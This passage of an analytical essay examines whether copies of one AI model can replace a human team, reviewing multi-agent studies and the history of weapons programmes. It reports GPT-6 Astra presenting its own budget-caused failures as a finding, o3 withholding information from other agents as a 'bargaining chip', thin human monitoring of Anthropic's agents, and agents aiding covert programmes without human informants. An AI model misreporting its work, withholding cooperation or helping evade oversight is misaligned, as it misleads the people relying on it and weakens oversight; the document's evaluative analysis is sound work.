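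Doubled progress may still reflect a lot of extra labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling progress takes about a fivefold speed-up of the researchers' work, and Anthropic's own estimate was much higher. But speeding up the existing staff fivefold is far less than adding a second staff of 131,000.

Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the investigation that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" part of its threshold for automated research. If she is right, Anthropic did so while still employing its research staff. Doubling the pace and replacing the staff, the two ways of crossing the threshold, can therefore happen years apart. Only replacing the staff would show that copies of one model can staff a team.

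Anthropic's agents receive very little human monitoring for dangerous behaviour. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and people see only about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week, Mint reports. If the agents run continuously, that is one case for every 100,000 agent-hours. These figures do not measure how long employees spend checking the quality of the agents' work.

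### From every role to the whole team

The weakest step in the argument from copying is from "the model can fill each role" to "the copies can do the team's work". In most teams, a single model cannot yet fill every role. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated Epoch AI's test in November with six models, and none met the standard for employees.

Even if a model could fill every role fairly well, the errors could add up. Suppose that a bridge design needs ten pieces of work, that an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and that one bad piece ruins the design. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, about 35% of the designs are sound. A reviewer who catches and fixes half of the errors raises this to about 60%. Testing the ten roles separately would give ten scores of 90%, which would overstate how often the team produces a sound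 design.

In Epoch AI's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who accepted the finding without checking it might plan the next month's work around it. Another copy of GPT-6 Astra might catch the mistake, but it could also miss it for the same reason the first copy made it.

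A team's work also includes tasks that fall between the specialists' jobs, such as noticing that a change to one part of the bridge affects another. Patel answers that noticing such things is the manager's job, and that a firm can copy managers too. If "every role" includes the project manager and the reviewer, copies that can fill every role can do the team's work almost by definition, but it is much harder to show that a model can fill them all. A model's scores in structural analysis or programming are poor evidence that it can run a project, and Amodei assumes this ability without arguing for it when he remarks that copies could collaborate as humans do.

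The evidence on planning is mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. This may reflect what users want as much as what the model can do, since even a client who hires expert engineers has to tell them what kind of bridge to build. Inside Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, so people are handing over larger pieces of work.

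Copies can matter for a threshold even if they replace only part of the team. If a model can fill eight of ten desk jobs with little review, a group that once had to recruit ten people needs only two and perhaps a part-time reviewer. Testing only whether the model can replace all ten would miss this change, and so would testing only whether it can replace the scarcest specialist.

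## The view that coordination limits what copies can replace

Some writers on organisations and software doubt that filling every role is enough to make a team. On this view, the members' skills set an upper limit on what a team can do, and coordination determines how close it gets to that limit. Running more copies of a model raises the limit cheaply, but a large group may waste more of its potential than a small one.

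### Losses in human groups

Frederick Brooks managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the project, and experienced colleagues have to stop and teach them. Somebody has to divide the work again, and more people have to keep each other informed.

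Suppose the ten engineers at the footbridge firm have four weeks left. That gives them 40 person-weeks, but the design needs 50. The firm hires three more engineers, who add 12 person-weeks on paper. If each newcomer spends two weeks learning the project and takes up a colleague's full time meanwhile, the training uses up 12 person-weeks and the firm gains nothing. Any time spent dividing up the work again makes the bridge later than if the firm had hired nobody.

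The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave a more general account in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). He argued that a group's actual productivity is its potential productivity minus the losses from working together. Some losses come from poor coordination, when people's efforts don't fit together, and others from reduced motivation, when people try less hard because they are in a group.

Coordination gets harder as a group grows because the number of pairs rises much faster than the number of people. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

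A hierarchy in which one manager oversees everyone else needs only 99 links for a hundred people. But the manager would spend more than eight hours a day giving each subordinate five minutes. Putting ten middle managers between the director and a hundred workers solves this, but a question from one worker to another may have to pass through two middle managers and the director, any of whom can delay or garble it.

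### How far extra workers can speed up a job

Some work can't be divided at all. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that this limits how much a computer gains from extra processors, and the same reasoning applies to people and agents. Suppose that a job takes one worker one unit of time. Several workers can share a fraction p of the job, but the remaining 1 − p has to happen one step after another. With n workers, the shared part takes p/n and the rest still takes 1 − p. The speed-up S is the old time divided by the new time:

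S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If p is 0.9, a hundred workers need 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, which is a speed-up of about 9.2. Adding more workers cannot bring the time below 0.1 of the original, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10.

Amdahl's law leaves out coordination. The simplest way to include it is to assume that each worker adds a fixed amount k to the total time, for example because an orchestrator has to brief every agent and read its report. The total time is then (1 − p) + p/n + kn. One more worker saves roughly p/n² and adds k, so the total time is shortest when the two are equal, at n = √(p/k).

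With k = 0.0001, the best size is √9,000, or about 95 workers, and the speed-up is about 8.4. If the job takes one worker 1,000 hours, this value of k means only six minutes per worker, but a thousand workers still reach a speed-up of only about 5, slightly less than ten workers would. The table shows the speed-ups for this job and for a case in which every pair of workers takes six minutes of the group's time.

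| Workers | No coordination cost | Six minutes per worker | Six minutes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 21 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 95 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0.02 |

The last column is a pessimistic estimate, in which pairs talk one after another while everybody else waits. If the pairs talk at the same time, the result is close to the previous column. The time a large group loses to communication therefore depends heavily on how it communicates.

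Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size, but a group can also use extra agents to do more work in the same time. John Gustafson made this point about computers in 1988. If a group of a hundred agents spends a tenth of its time on sequential steps and the rest working in parallel, it does about 90 times as much work as a single agent would in that time. This helps a client who wants many bridge designs to choose from, but is of little use when the client needs a single design quickly.

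The law also applies to people, so it doesn't show that agents can't replace a human team. With p at 0.9, ten engineers work about 5.3 times as fast as one. A single agent that had all their skills and worked six times as fast as one engineer would finish before them without having to coordinate. If powerful AI is as fast as Amodei expects, a few fast agents may replace a team more easily than many slow ones, as long as each can keep track of enough of the project.

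### Tests on small groups of agents

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether Amdahl's law describes groups of agents. They gave one to five copies of a model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2) a programming project of 20 small functions, each with a ready-made test. In the most divisible projects, 18 of the functions were independent of each other. In the least divisible, 16 formed a chain in which each function depended on the one before it.

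In the first experiment, a program assigned the functions in advance and gave each chain to a single agent. As Amdahl's law predicts, the groups gained the most speed on the divisible projects and very little on the chains. The speed-up on the divisible projects was typically about 2.2, below the law's limit of about 3.6 for five agents.

In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions and could send each other messages. The median speed-up fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the self-organised groups were typically slower than one agent working alone. They also failed a median of 19 tests while working, compared with 4 for the groups with assigned work.

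Mieczkowski and colleagues traced these losses to conflicts and idle time. Agents edited the same file at once, rewrote each other's finished work, or started a function before the one it depended on was ready. In one run, three copies of Gemini all claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places while another planned to round to three. Among the idle agents, a copy of Claude sent the same message in thirteen consecutive rounds, saying it was still blocked, and others congratulated their teammates.

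Self-organisation had one advantage, which was that other agents could take over a slow agent's unfinished functions. A slow agent therefore typically delayed the group by 1.4 seconds per round instead of 2.6. On the chains, groups with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent but were only 1.13 times as fast on average. A comparison at matched compute would therefore be less favourable to them.

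The figure of 0.88 probably overstates how well the self-organised groups performed. The researchers repeated runs that exceeded the time limit up to twice and excluded those that still failed. Only the self-organised groups timed out, and they needed 91 repeats. The agents also reported for themselves when a function was complete, and nobody checked at that point whether it passed its test.

However, the functions were so small that the agents spent a large share of their time coordinating. If two engineers need ten minutes to agree on who does what, it makes little difference when each part takes a week. The groups with assigned work also had an unusual advantage, because the researchers had written out in advance which functions depended on which. Engineers designing a real bridge have to find such dependencies themselves, such as a heavier deck needing larger foundations. The experiment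 shows that agents benefit from a good division of labour, but it doesn't show that an agent can devise one.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for Brooks's problem in larger groups. They had groups of one to 32 copies of a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. The average number of tokens per agent fell as the group grew to about eight members (six for a cinema booking system), then rose.

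The experiment doesn't show that eight is the best size for a group of agents. Total token use kept rising as the groups grew, and the tokens per agent may have fallen at first simply because each agent had less to do. Wu and colleagues also didn't report how good each group's application was or how long the group took, so the experiment provides no measure of delay, which was Brooks's concern.

Wu and colleagues tested a version of Brooks's remedy, which was to organise programmers like a surgical team, with specialists supporting one chief. In their version, a coordinator assigns work to specialised agents, which mostly communicate through it. On five applications, this group completed 85.7% of the required functionality, compared with 82.0% for the single-agent baseline, the coding tool Claude Code. Both used about the same number of tokens.

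The surgical team took longer, averaging 214.5 seconds against 159.7. Most of the gap came from one inventory application, and the gap on the other four averaged about nine seconds. Five applications are too few to show that either arrangement is better, but the result suggests that a hierarchy can avoid most coordination overhead on small projects.

### Copies that withhold information

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) used a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other to test whether agents suffer only from the coordination losses that Steiner described. One might expect this because a copy of a model has no career to protect and works with copies of itself.

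Ten copies of a model play for twenty rounds, with a hundred pieces of information divided among them. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces, most of which other agents hold. On its turn, an agent can request information, send it to others and submit finished tasks. Agents can send messages without penalty and keep the information they send, and a public directory lists which agent holds each piece. Every agent is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue, but earns its own revenue only from the tasks it submits.

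A simple program that always asks for what it needs, answers every request and submits immediately completes about 204 tasks. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161, or 79% of that. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across the eight models that the researchers tested, general ability had almost no correlation with performance in the game, though eight is too few to establish this firmly.

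To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software answered all requests, o3 reached 95% of the maximum, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. When software made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached 15%. About 39% of the private notes that o3 wrote during the game contained language about withholding or bargaining. One called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". These notes match o3's behaviour, though they may not reveal what caused it.

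The shortfall in output looks more like a loss of motivation than of coordination, and two simple changes reduced it. A small bonus for sharing information nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks. Three short instructions (request what you need, send what others request, submit as soon as you can) doubled GPT-5-mini's output. No model reached the maximum output with either change.

The researchers also doubled the agents from ten to twenty and report that Gemini 2.5 Pro's "pipeline efficiency" fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. They define this as the share of tasks an agent submits out of those for which it already has all the information. However, every percentage they give for the groups of twenty language-model agents equals the total number of completed tasks divided by 400 (roughly the most that twenty agents could complete), so the two figures measure different things.

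The number of completed tasks allows a fairer comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 tasks with ten agents and about 293 with twenty, so its share of the maximum fell from 79% to 73%. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell further, from 65% to 51%. DeepSeek-R1 completed 84 tasks with ten agents and 82 with twenty. Larger groups were less efficient, but for the best model the loss was much smaller than the reported fall suggests. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate better.

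### Weapons programmes with plenty of staff

The history of weapons programmes also supports the coordination view. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that gathering the necessary experts and information does not guarantee a programme's success. Its management, structure and social environment can either help the experts or hold them back. Her 2014 book of the same title applies this argument to the American and Soviet programmes and to smaller ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

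The Soviet programme had a great deal of money and staff, but secrecy, political interference and rivalry hampered it, according to a published discussion of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*). Its facilities worked in isolation, so progress at one did not spread to the others, and some staff falsified results. In her reply to the reviewers, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that by the 1960s the programme had achieved about as much as the American one, despite starting twenty years earlier. It then expanded enormously in secret but failed to produce the new kinds of weapon it was working on.

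The American programme had good scientists, but it suffered from divided management, repeated reorganisations and low priority. After almost three decades it had not produced a weapon that suited the armed forces. In Iraq, the regime replaced scientists with party loyalists. South Africa's programme was free of political interference, but its director used that freedom to enrich himself. His conduct is an example of the principal-agent problem, which Patel thinks copies would solve inside a firm.

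Ben Ouagrham-Gormley particularly emphasizes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully write down and usually pass on by working together. Aum Shinrikyo lost some of it when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. Similarly, after experienced staff retired from its nuclear programme, the American government struggled to make a material that it had made before.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, one of the reviewers, asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as the book claims. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may even have helped by protecting scientists from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that some directors and politicians worked around the system, but the rest of the programme didn't benefit.

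She also accepts that the American and Soviet programmes both produced working weapons. Her history is therefore good evidence that poor organisation wastes skilled labour and causes long delays, but weaker evidence that it stops a large programme altogether. The three smaller programmes failed, but they had less expertise and money as well as bad management, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

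An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs applies this history to AI. Since the 1980s, people have expected one new technology after another to remove the need for expertise. The main obstacles turned out to be building up tacit knowledge and integrating scientific, engineering and organisational work. This is a good reason to be cautious about similar predictions for AI. But agents might take on some of the planning and integration, which earlier technologies could not do at all.

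### What changes when the workers are agents

Supporters of the copying view can reply that many of these problems arise only with people. A new agent can read the project's records in minutes without taking up a colleague's time. If the footbridge firm added three agents instead of three engineers, it would avoid nearly all of the 12 person-weeks it lost to training. Agents don't resign either, and an operator can save an agent's records and later start another copy from them. Reorganising agents takes a new set of instructions, so it would not disrupt them for months as it does people.

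The reply is also strong on secrecy. A covert programme keeps its groups apart partly because anyone who knows the whole plan could reveal it. A person who controls a hundred agents can let all of them see everything without adding a hundred potential informants, although the company that provides the model may detect the misuse. If secrecy and mistrust held back human programmes as much as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes, agents could remove one of the main obstacles, and her history would be a reason to worry more about them, at least for work they can do on a computer.

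Open records help only if agents read them, and the total amount of reading grows much faster than the group. Summaries shorten the reading but omit some information. A laboratory's tacit knowledge never enters the records. Faster agents can shorten a sequence of steps, but they still have to wait for a physical test or a client's decision.

Shared information doesn't prevent conflicting decisions either. The three copies of Gemini that claimed the same function could see a list of who was doing what, but they acted before it updated. In Yadav and colleagues' game, every agent could look up who had the information it needed, but many still did not get that information. Neither experiment gave the agents each other's complete records, so the reply could still be right about groups that have them.

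The most encouraging results for the copying view are those in which a simple rule, such as assigning functions in advance or telling agents to answer requests, recovered much of the loss. But in both cases, researchers who already understood the task supplied the rule. Unless agents can be trained to organise themselves, every new project may need someone who understands the task to organise the group.

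## Whether several agents beat one agent given the same compute

A group of agents usually uses more tokens than a single agent, so only a comparison that gives both the same compute can show whether the group gains anything from working together.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released in 2024, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. The model got 64.3% right when it answered each question once, and 68.7% when it answered each question ten times and the researchers took the most common answer. The best group got 71.4%. In that group, five copies of the model answered each question, further layers of copies read and improved the answers, and a last copy combined them. Of the group's 7.1-point gain over a single answer, 4.4 points came from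 using more compute and only 2.7 from the exchange between copies.

Even the 2.7-point difference is uncertain. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of almost three points, although the comparison is more precise than that suggests because every method answered the same questions. The result also depends on how the single agent uses its compute. Llama did worse when it repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer than when it made one attempt, so comparing the group only with this method would have made the group look far better.

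"The same budget" can mean the same number of tokens, the same time, the same hardware or the same money. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared several harnesses, giving each the same model, the same graphics processor and 24 hours. One long session cost about $12 in model usage, because the model reread a growing history at every step. A harness called AiScientist, which splits the work among shorter sessions, cost about $2. Renting the processor for a day costs $24 to $85, so the relative difference in total cost was much smaller.

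### Results on six kinds of task

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the broadest of these comparisons, tested one agent against four kinds of group. The first version covered 180 configurations (combinations of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark) on four benchmarks, and the latest covers 260 on six. The study uses three models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

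Most groups had three working agents. In the independent arrangement, the agents didn't communicate, and the harness joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised arrangement, an orchestrator assigned the work, checked the results and could run up to five rounds. In the decentralised arrangement, the agents debated for three rounds and tried to agree. The hybrid arrangement had an orchestrator but also let the agents send each other some messages.

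The table shows the average success rates. Some of the worst-group figures are calculated from percentage changes in the paper.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
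| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many web pages | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Making items in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

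Across all six benchmarks, the groups did 0.3% worse than the single agents on average, but they did much better in finance and much worse in PlanCraft. Finance questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's official filings and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent working through the same sources one by one tended to cover too few of them.

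PlanCraft tasks are short sequences of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A centralised group assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although all of them could already see the inventory. Amdahl's law would predict little gain from dividing such a task, but not a loss. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to the token budget, since tokens used for messages are no longer available for planning.

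In the same experiments, groups took more turns than a single agent, which needed 7.2 on average. The increase was 58% for independent groups, 263% for decentralised ones, 285% for centralised ones and 515% for hybrids. The overlap between agents' work ranged from 0.41 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 means identical output. Some overlap is useful because agents can notice each other's mistakes, but very high overlap was associated with lower success.

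The third measure, error amplification, estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause within a run. It was 17.2 for independent groups, 7.8 for decentralised ones, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralised ones. Single agents failed on 53% of tasks and independent groups on 63%, so independent groups failed 1.2 times as often, not 17 times. Centralised groups failed on 54%, so checking by an orchestrator probably prevented some errors, but it didn't make the group more reliable than one agent.

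It is doubtful that the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement had the same number of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per task. But a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three debating agents could take 27 between them and three subagents under an orchestrator could take 45. They also report that the single agent had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the centralised group. Since the two succeeded about equally often, the group must have used about three times as many tokens. If so, the groups' failure to win on average counts more strongly against them, but part of their gain in finance may come from the larger budget.

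### Whether stronger agents gain less from a group

Kim and colleagues found that a group helps less as the single agent improves, and that the benefit disappears once the single agent solves about 45% of tasks. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 nano solved 5% of the tasks alone and 35% in its best group. GPT-5 mini solved 40% alone and 50% in its best group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% alone and at most 70% in a group. Across SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the best group beat the single agent when that agent scored below 45% and failed to beat it otherwise, with one exception in 16 cases.

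Chance explains part of this pattern. Each score is based on only 20 tasks, so one task is worth five points. A single agent's score depends partly on luck, and the lower it happens to be, the easier it is for a group to beat. Picking the best of four groups also favours the groups.

The figure of 45% comes from a regression, an equation that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score and the measures of coordination. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

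0.040 − 0.236 × B

where B is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. This is zero when B is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. At higher scores, extra agents lower the predicted result. But the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the turning point could be well below or above 45%.

Kim and colleagues call the shrinking benefit of extra agents their most robust finding because it holds up after a correction for the similarity of results from the same benchmark. But the result that holds up is a different and unsurprising one, that groups do better on tasks that are easier for a single agent. The number for the shrinking benefit, 0.236, has a p-value of 0.004 before the correction and 0.105 after it. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong by chance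 if there is no real effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.) The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests.

The regression explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations that Kim and colleagues held back to test it, or 41% with another measure of the models' ability. A regression on only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add very little explanatory power. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) reported 51% for the earlier version, which used four benchmarks.

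The regression correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations. It did worse on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three, but another arrangement was better each time. The results still fit the claim that stronger agents gain less. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best group, while one Gemini model rose from 36% to 50% and the other from 34% to 48%.

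Brilliantov and colleagues provide independent support from machine-learning engineering. They compared a single agent session with four published harnesses, most of which organise several sessions or agents. With strong models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, no harness clearly beat the single session. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one harness had a higher average than the single session, but the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that a strong agent already plans, tests and revises its own work, so a harness that imposes these steps adds little.

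### What two copies lose by sharing information

Members of a group have to pass information to each other, and Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much this hurts performance. They wrote 32 kinds of puzzle that one copy of a model can usually solve, then split each puzzle in half between two copies, so that neither could find the answer without the other's facts. At the footbridge firm, this would be like giving one engineer the soil survey and another the weight of the deck, then asking them to size the foundations.

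The collaboration tax is the score of one copy with the whole puzzle minus the score of two copies that each have half. The single copy could revise its answer once, while the pair could exchange up to 50 messages. The comparison therefore doesn't match compute, but the mismatch probably favours the pair. Sun and colleagues tested eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and ran each model 50 times on each kind of puzzle.

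All eleven models did worse on average working together than alone. The weakest lost about half of their solo performance, and better models lost steadily less. Every model lost the most on puzzles about routes and positions, where two agents may count squares from different corners and one wrong step ruins the rest of the path. They lost the least on puzzles about satisfying a set of constraints.

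The conversations usually failed in one or more of four ways. An agent stated a fact that neither half of the puzzle contained, didn't ask its partner for a missing fact, proposed an answer before either agent had combined the two halves, or accepted its partner's answer without working it out again. Telling the agents to avoid all four mistakes recovered about 38% of the loss (±14 points). Much of the loss therefore comes from poor conversational habits, which a better prompt or harness can partly correct.

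In Yadav and colleagues' information-sharing game, by contrast, more capable models did not reliably cooperate better, perhaps because each agent earned its own revenue. The pairs in Sun and colleagues' puzzles shared a single answer, so they had no reason to withhold information.

The puzzles measure only what agents lose by working together, because one copy could hold every puzzle in its context and a second copy had nothing to add. They don't measure whether a group's benefits would outweigh that loss on a job too big for one agent, as designing a bridge is for one engineer. Sun and colleagues also tested only pairs.

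### A group of small models against one large model

Groups look better in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR. The paper compared two setups that used Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In one, an orchestrator with 8 billion weights directed three subagents, one to search the web, one to write and run code, and one to read files. The other was a single agent with 32 billion weights and the same kinds of tools.

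When the group and the single model could both write out their reasoning before acting, they tied at 23.0% on GAIA, a test of tasks that need tools. The group won on AIME, a mathematics competition, by 55% to 45%. Those scores are consistent with a set of 60 problems, which would make the difference six problems. The group lost narrowly on graduate-level science questions (58.6% to 60.1%) and on questions that combine several facts (14% to 15%). It also lost on HLE, a very hard exam on which both did badly (4% to 6.5%). In the workshop abstract, Żywot and colleagues claimed that small groups "consistently outperform" much larger single models. In the full paper, they claim only that small groups can do so, which better fits one win, one tie and three losses.

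The group's main achievement was nearly matching a model four times its size. It also beat a single agent of its own size on all five tests, for example by 58.6% to 45.5% on the science questions. The single agent used about 19,500 tokens per question, while the groups used between 9,100 and 11,700.

However, the group's orchestrator also had the advantage of working from a short, organised record of earlier results, while the single agent reread its whole history at each turn. A single agent with the same kind of record might have done as well. The experiment shows that this design saves tokens, but it doesn't show that using several agents causes the saving.

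Żywot and colleagues found that careful planning by the orchestrator mattered most. Letting the orchestrator reason raised the GAIA score from 12.7% to 23.0%, while letting only the subagents reason raised it to 15.8%. Once the orchestrator could reason, the size of the subagents made almost no difference, even when they had only 1.7 billion parameters. A larger orchestrator didn't consistently help either.

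Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus. For models from all three companies, groups with a weak orchestrator and strong subagents did slightly better than groups with a strong orchestrator and weak subagents. The results probably differ because the subagents did different work. In Żywot and colleagues' system, each subagent carried out a small, well-defined request. A subagent that searches many web pages must decide for itself what to look for and what to believe, so a weak one does more damage.

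### Choosing the best of several attempts

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same task and keep the best result. This needs no coordination until the end, when somebody has to recognise the best result.

Extra attempts by copies of the same agent help less than independent attempts would, because copies tend to fail on the same questions. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^N. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran GLM-4.7-Flash, a small Chinese model, on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts on the web. One attempt succeeded 27% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of eight would succeed about 92% of the time (1 − 0.73⁸), but at least one succeeded on only 59% of the questions.

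The group then has to pick the right answer without knowing which attempts succeeded. The table shows how well different methods did this on BrowseComp and on a sample of HLE questions.

| GLM-4.7-Flash | BrowseComp | HLE |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 27% | 25% |
| Most common of eight answers | 33% | 26% |
| Answer with the highest stated confidence | 51% | 31% |
| Answer from an agent that inspects all eight attempts | 56% | 37% |
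| At least one of the eight answers is right | 59% | 51% |

On BrowseComp, the last agent came close to the limit. It can compare the proposed answers with the web pages found during the eight attempts, which added only about 6% to the cost of the attempts. On HLE, it fell 14 points short of the limit, probably because checking an expert's answer takes nearly as much expertise as finding it. Majority voting did poorly on both tests because copies of one model often agree on a wrong answer.

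Lee and colleagues found similar gains with two larger models, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, but they didn't test a single agent with eight times the budget. They capped each attempt at 100 tool calls, so the results show what extra attempts can add but not whether several attempts are better than one longer attempt.

Brilliantov and colleagues ran into the same problem in machine-learning engineering. Their agents entered past competitions from the website Kaggle, in which people build models to make predictions from data. One test, on 14 competitions, compared a single session of GLM 5.2 with three simultaneous sessions on the same machine. The two setups had the same time and hardware, but apparently not the same number of tokens. The table shows the percentage of human entries that the agents beat.

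| Arrangement | Entry the system chose | Best entry it produced |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 66.5 | 69.3 |
| One session that can use subagents | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Three separate sessions | 67.8 | 71.8 |
| Three sessions that exchange messages | 58.9 | 68.6 |

Three separate sessions raised the best entry's score by 2.5 points but the chosen entry's score by only 1.3, and both differences are within the margin of error. An agent chooses by testing its entries on data it has set aside. The entry that scores highest on that data may just have been lucky, which is more likely when there are more entries. Separate sessions may also test their entries in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

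Messages between agents hardly changed the quality of the best entry, but they made the agents much worse at choosing which entry to submit. With messages, the chosen entry would have won a medal in 33% of competitions, compared with 56% for a single session. Brilliantov and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between tasks. A group does better than one agent when its members can work on separate parts, as in finance, and worse when every step depends on the previous one or the agents must keep exchanging facts. Extra attempts help when someone can easily recognise a good result. Otherwise, the group has many candidates and no easy way to choose among them.

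The strength of the models also matters. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models gain less from working in a group, while Sun and colleagues found that they also lose less. Groups will become more useful as models improve if the losses shrink faster than the gains, but a single agent will be enough if the reverse happens. No study has measured both on the same tasks, so it is too early to extrapolate from either result.

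Most of the models are also old. Kim and colleagues' newest were GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 models, and Żywot and colleagues used Qwen3, from 2025. Sun and colleagues included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but most of their models were older. Brilliantov and colleagues tested the most recent models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, both from 2026. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and nobody appears to have repeated the results on them.

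### What a test with one agent can miss

A capability threshold depends on what an attacker can do with the money available, not on how efficiently they spend each token. An attacker who can afford eight attempts will make them even if seven are wasted. Matched-compute results are still useful to evaluators because if one agent with the full budget does as well as a group, they can test only that agent. But they have to give it the full budget, which a single agent can't always use. For example, one agent can't finish in a day the hundred days' worth of work that a hundred agents can.

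A one-agent test is most likely to understate the danger on tasks that are easy to divide and whose results are easy to check. If a developer set the limit at 50% on a test like Finance Agent, a single agent would stay below it with 35%, but a centralised group of the same models would cross it with 63%. If Kim and colleagues are right that groups help most where single agents score low, this problem is especially important for dangerous capabilities, because developers mostly want to know about tasks that a model can't yet do reliably.

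Extra attempts probably help more with cyberattacks than with weapons design. An agent can often find out immediately whether an attack on a test system works, but a weapons team can't check a new design this easily.

A one-agent test can also overstate what a group can do. The models that solved 57% of the PlanCraft tasks when working alone solved at most 35% in groups. This drop hardly reduces the danger from a task that one agent can complete, since an attacker whose group fails can go back to one agent. It matters more for projects too large for one agent, where good scores on the separate parts don't account for the work of sharing information and choosing among results.

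The studies don't cover projects of that size. Kim and colleagues' finance questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, and their largest groups had nine agents. Brilliantov and colleagues' sessions lasted a day, but at most three ran at once.

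## Whether copies of one model supply the variety of expertise a team needs

A soils engineer and a vibration specialist at a footbridge firm know different things and make different mistakes, so one may notice when the other is wrong. Copies of one model share their training, so any variety among them has to come from their instructions, what they have read since training, or chance.

### How much another opinion adds

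Suppose eleven judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and the group goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, the group is right about 92% of the time, an effect the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. If the judges always give the same answer, the group is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

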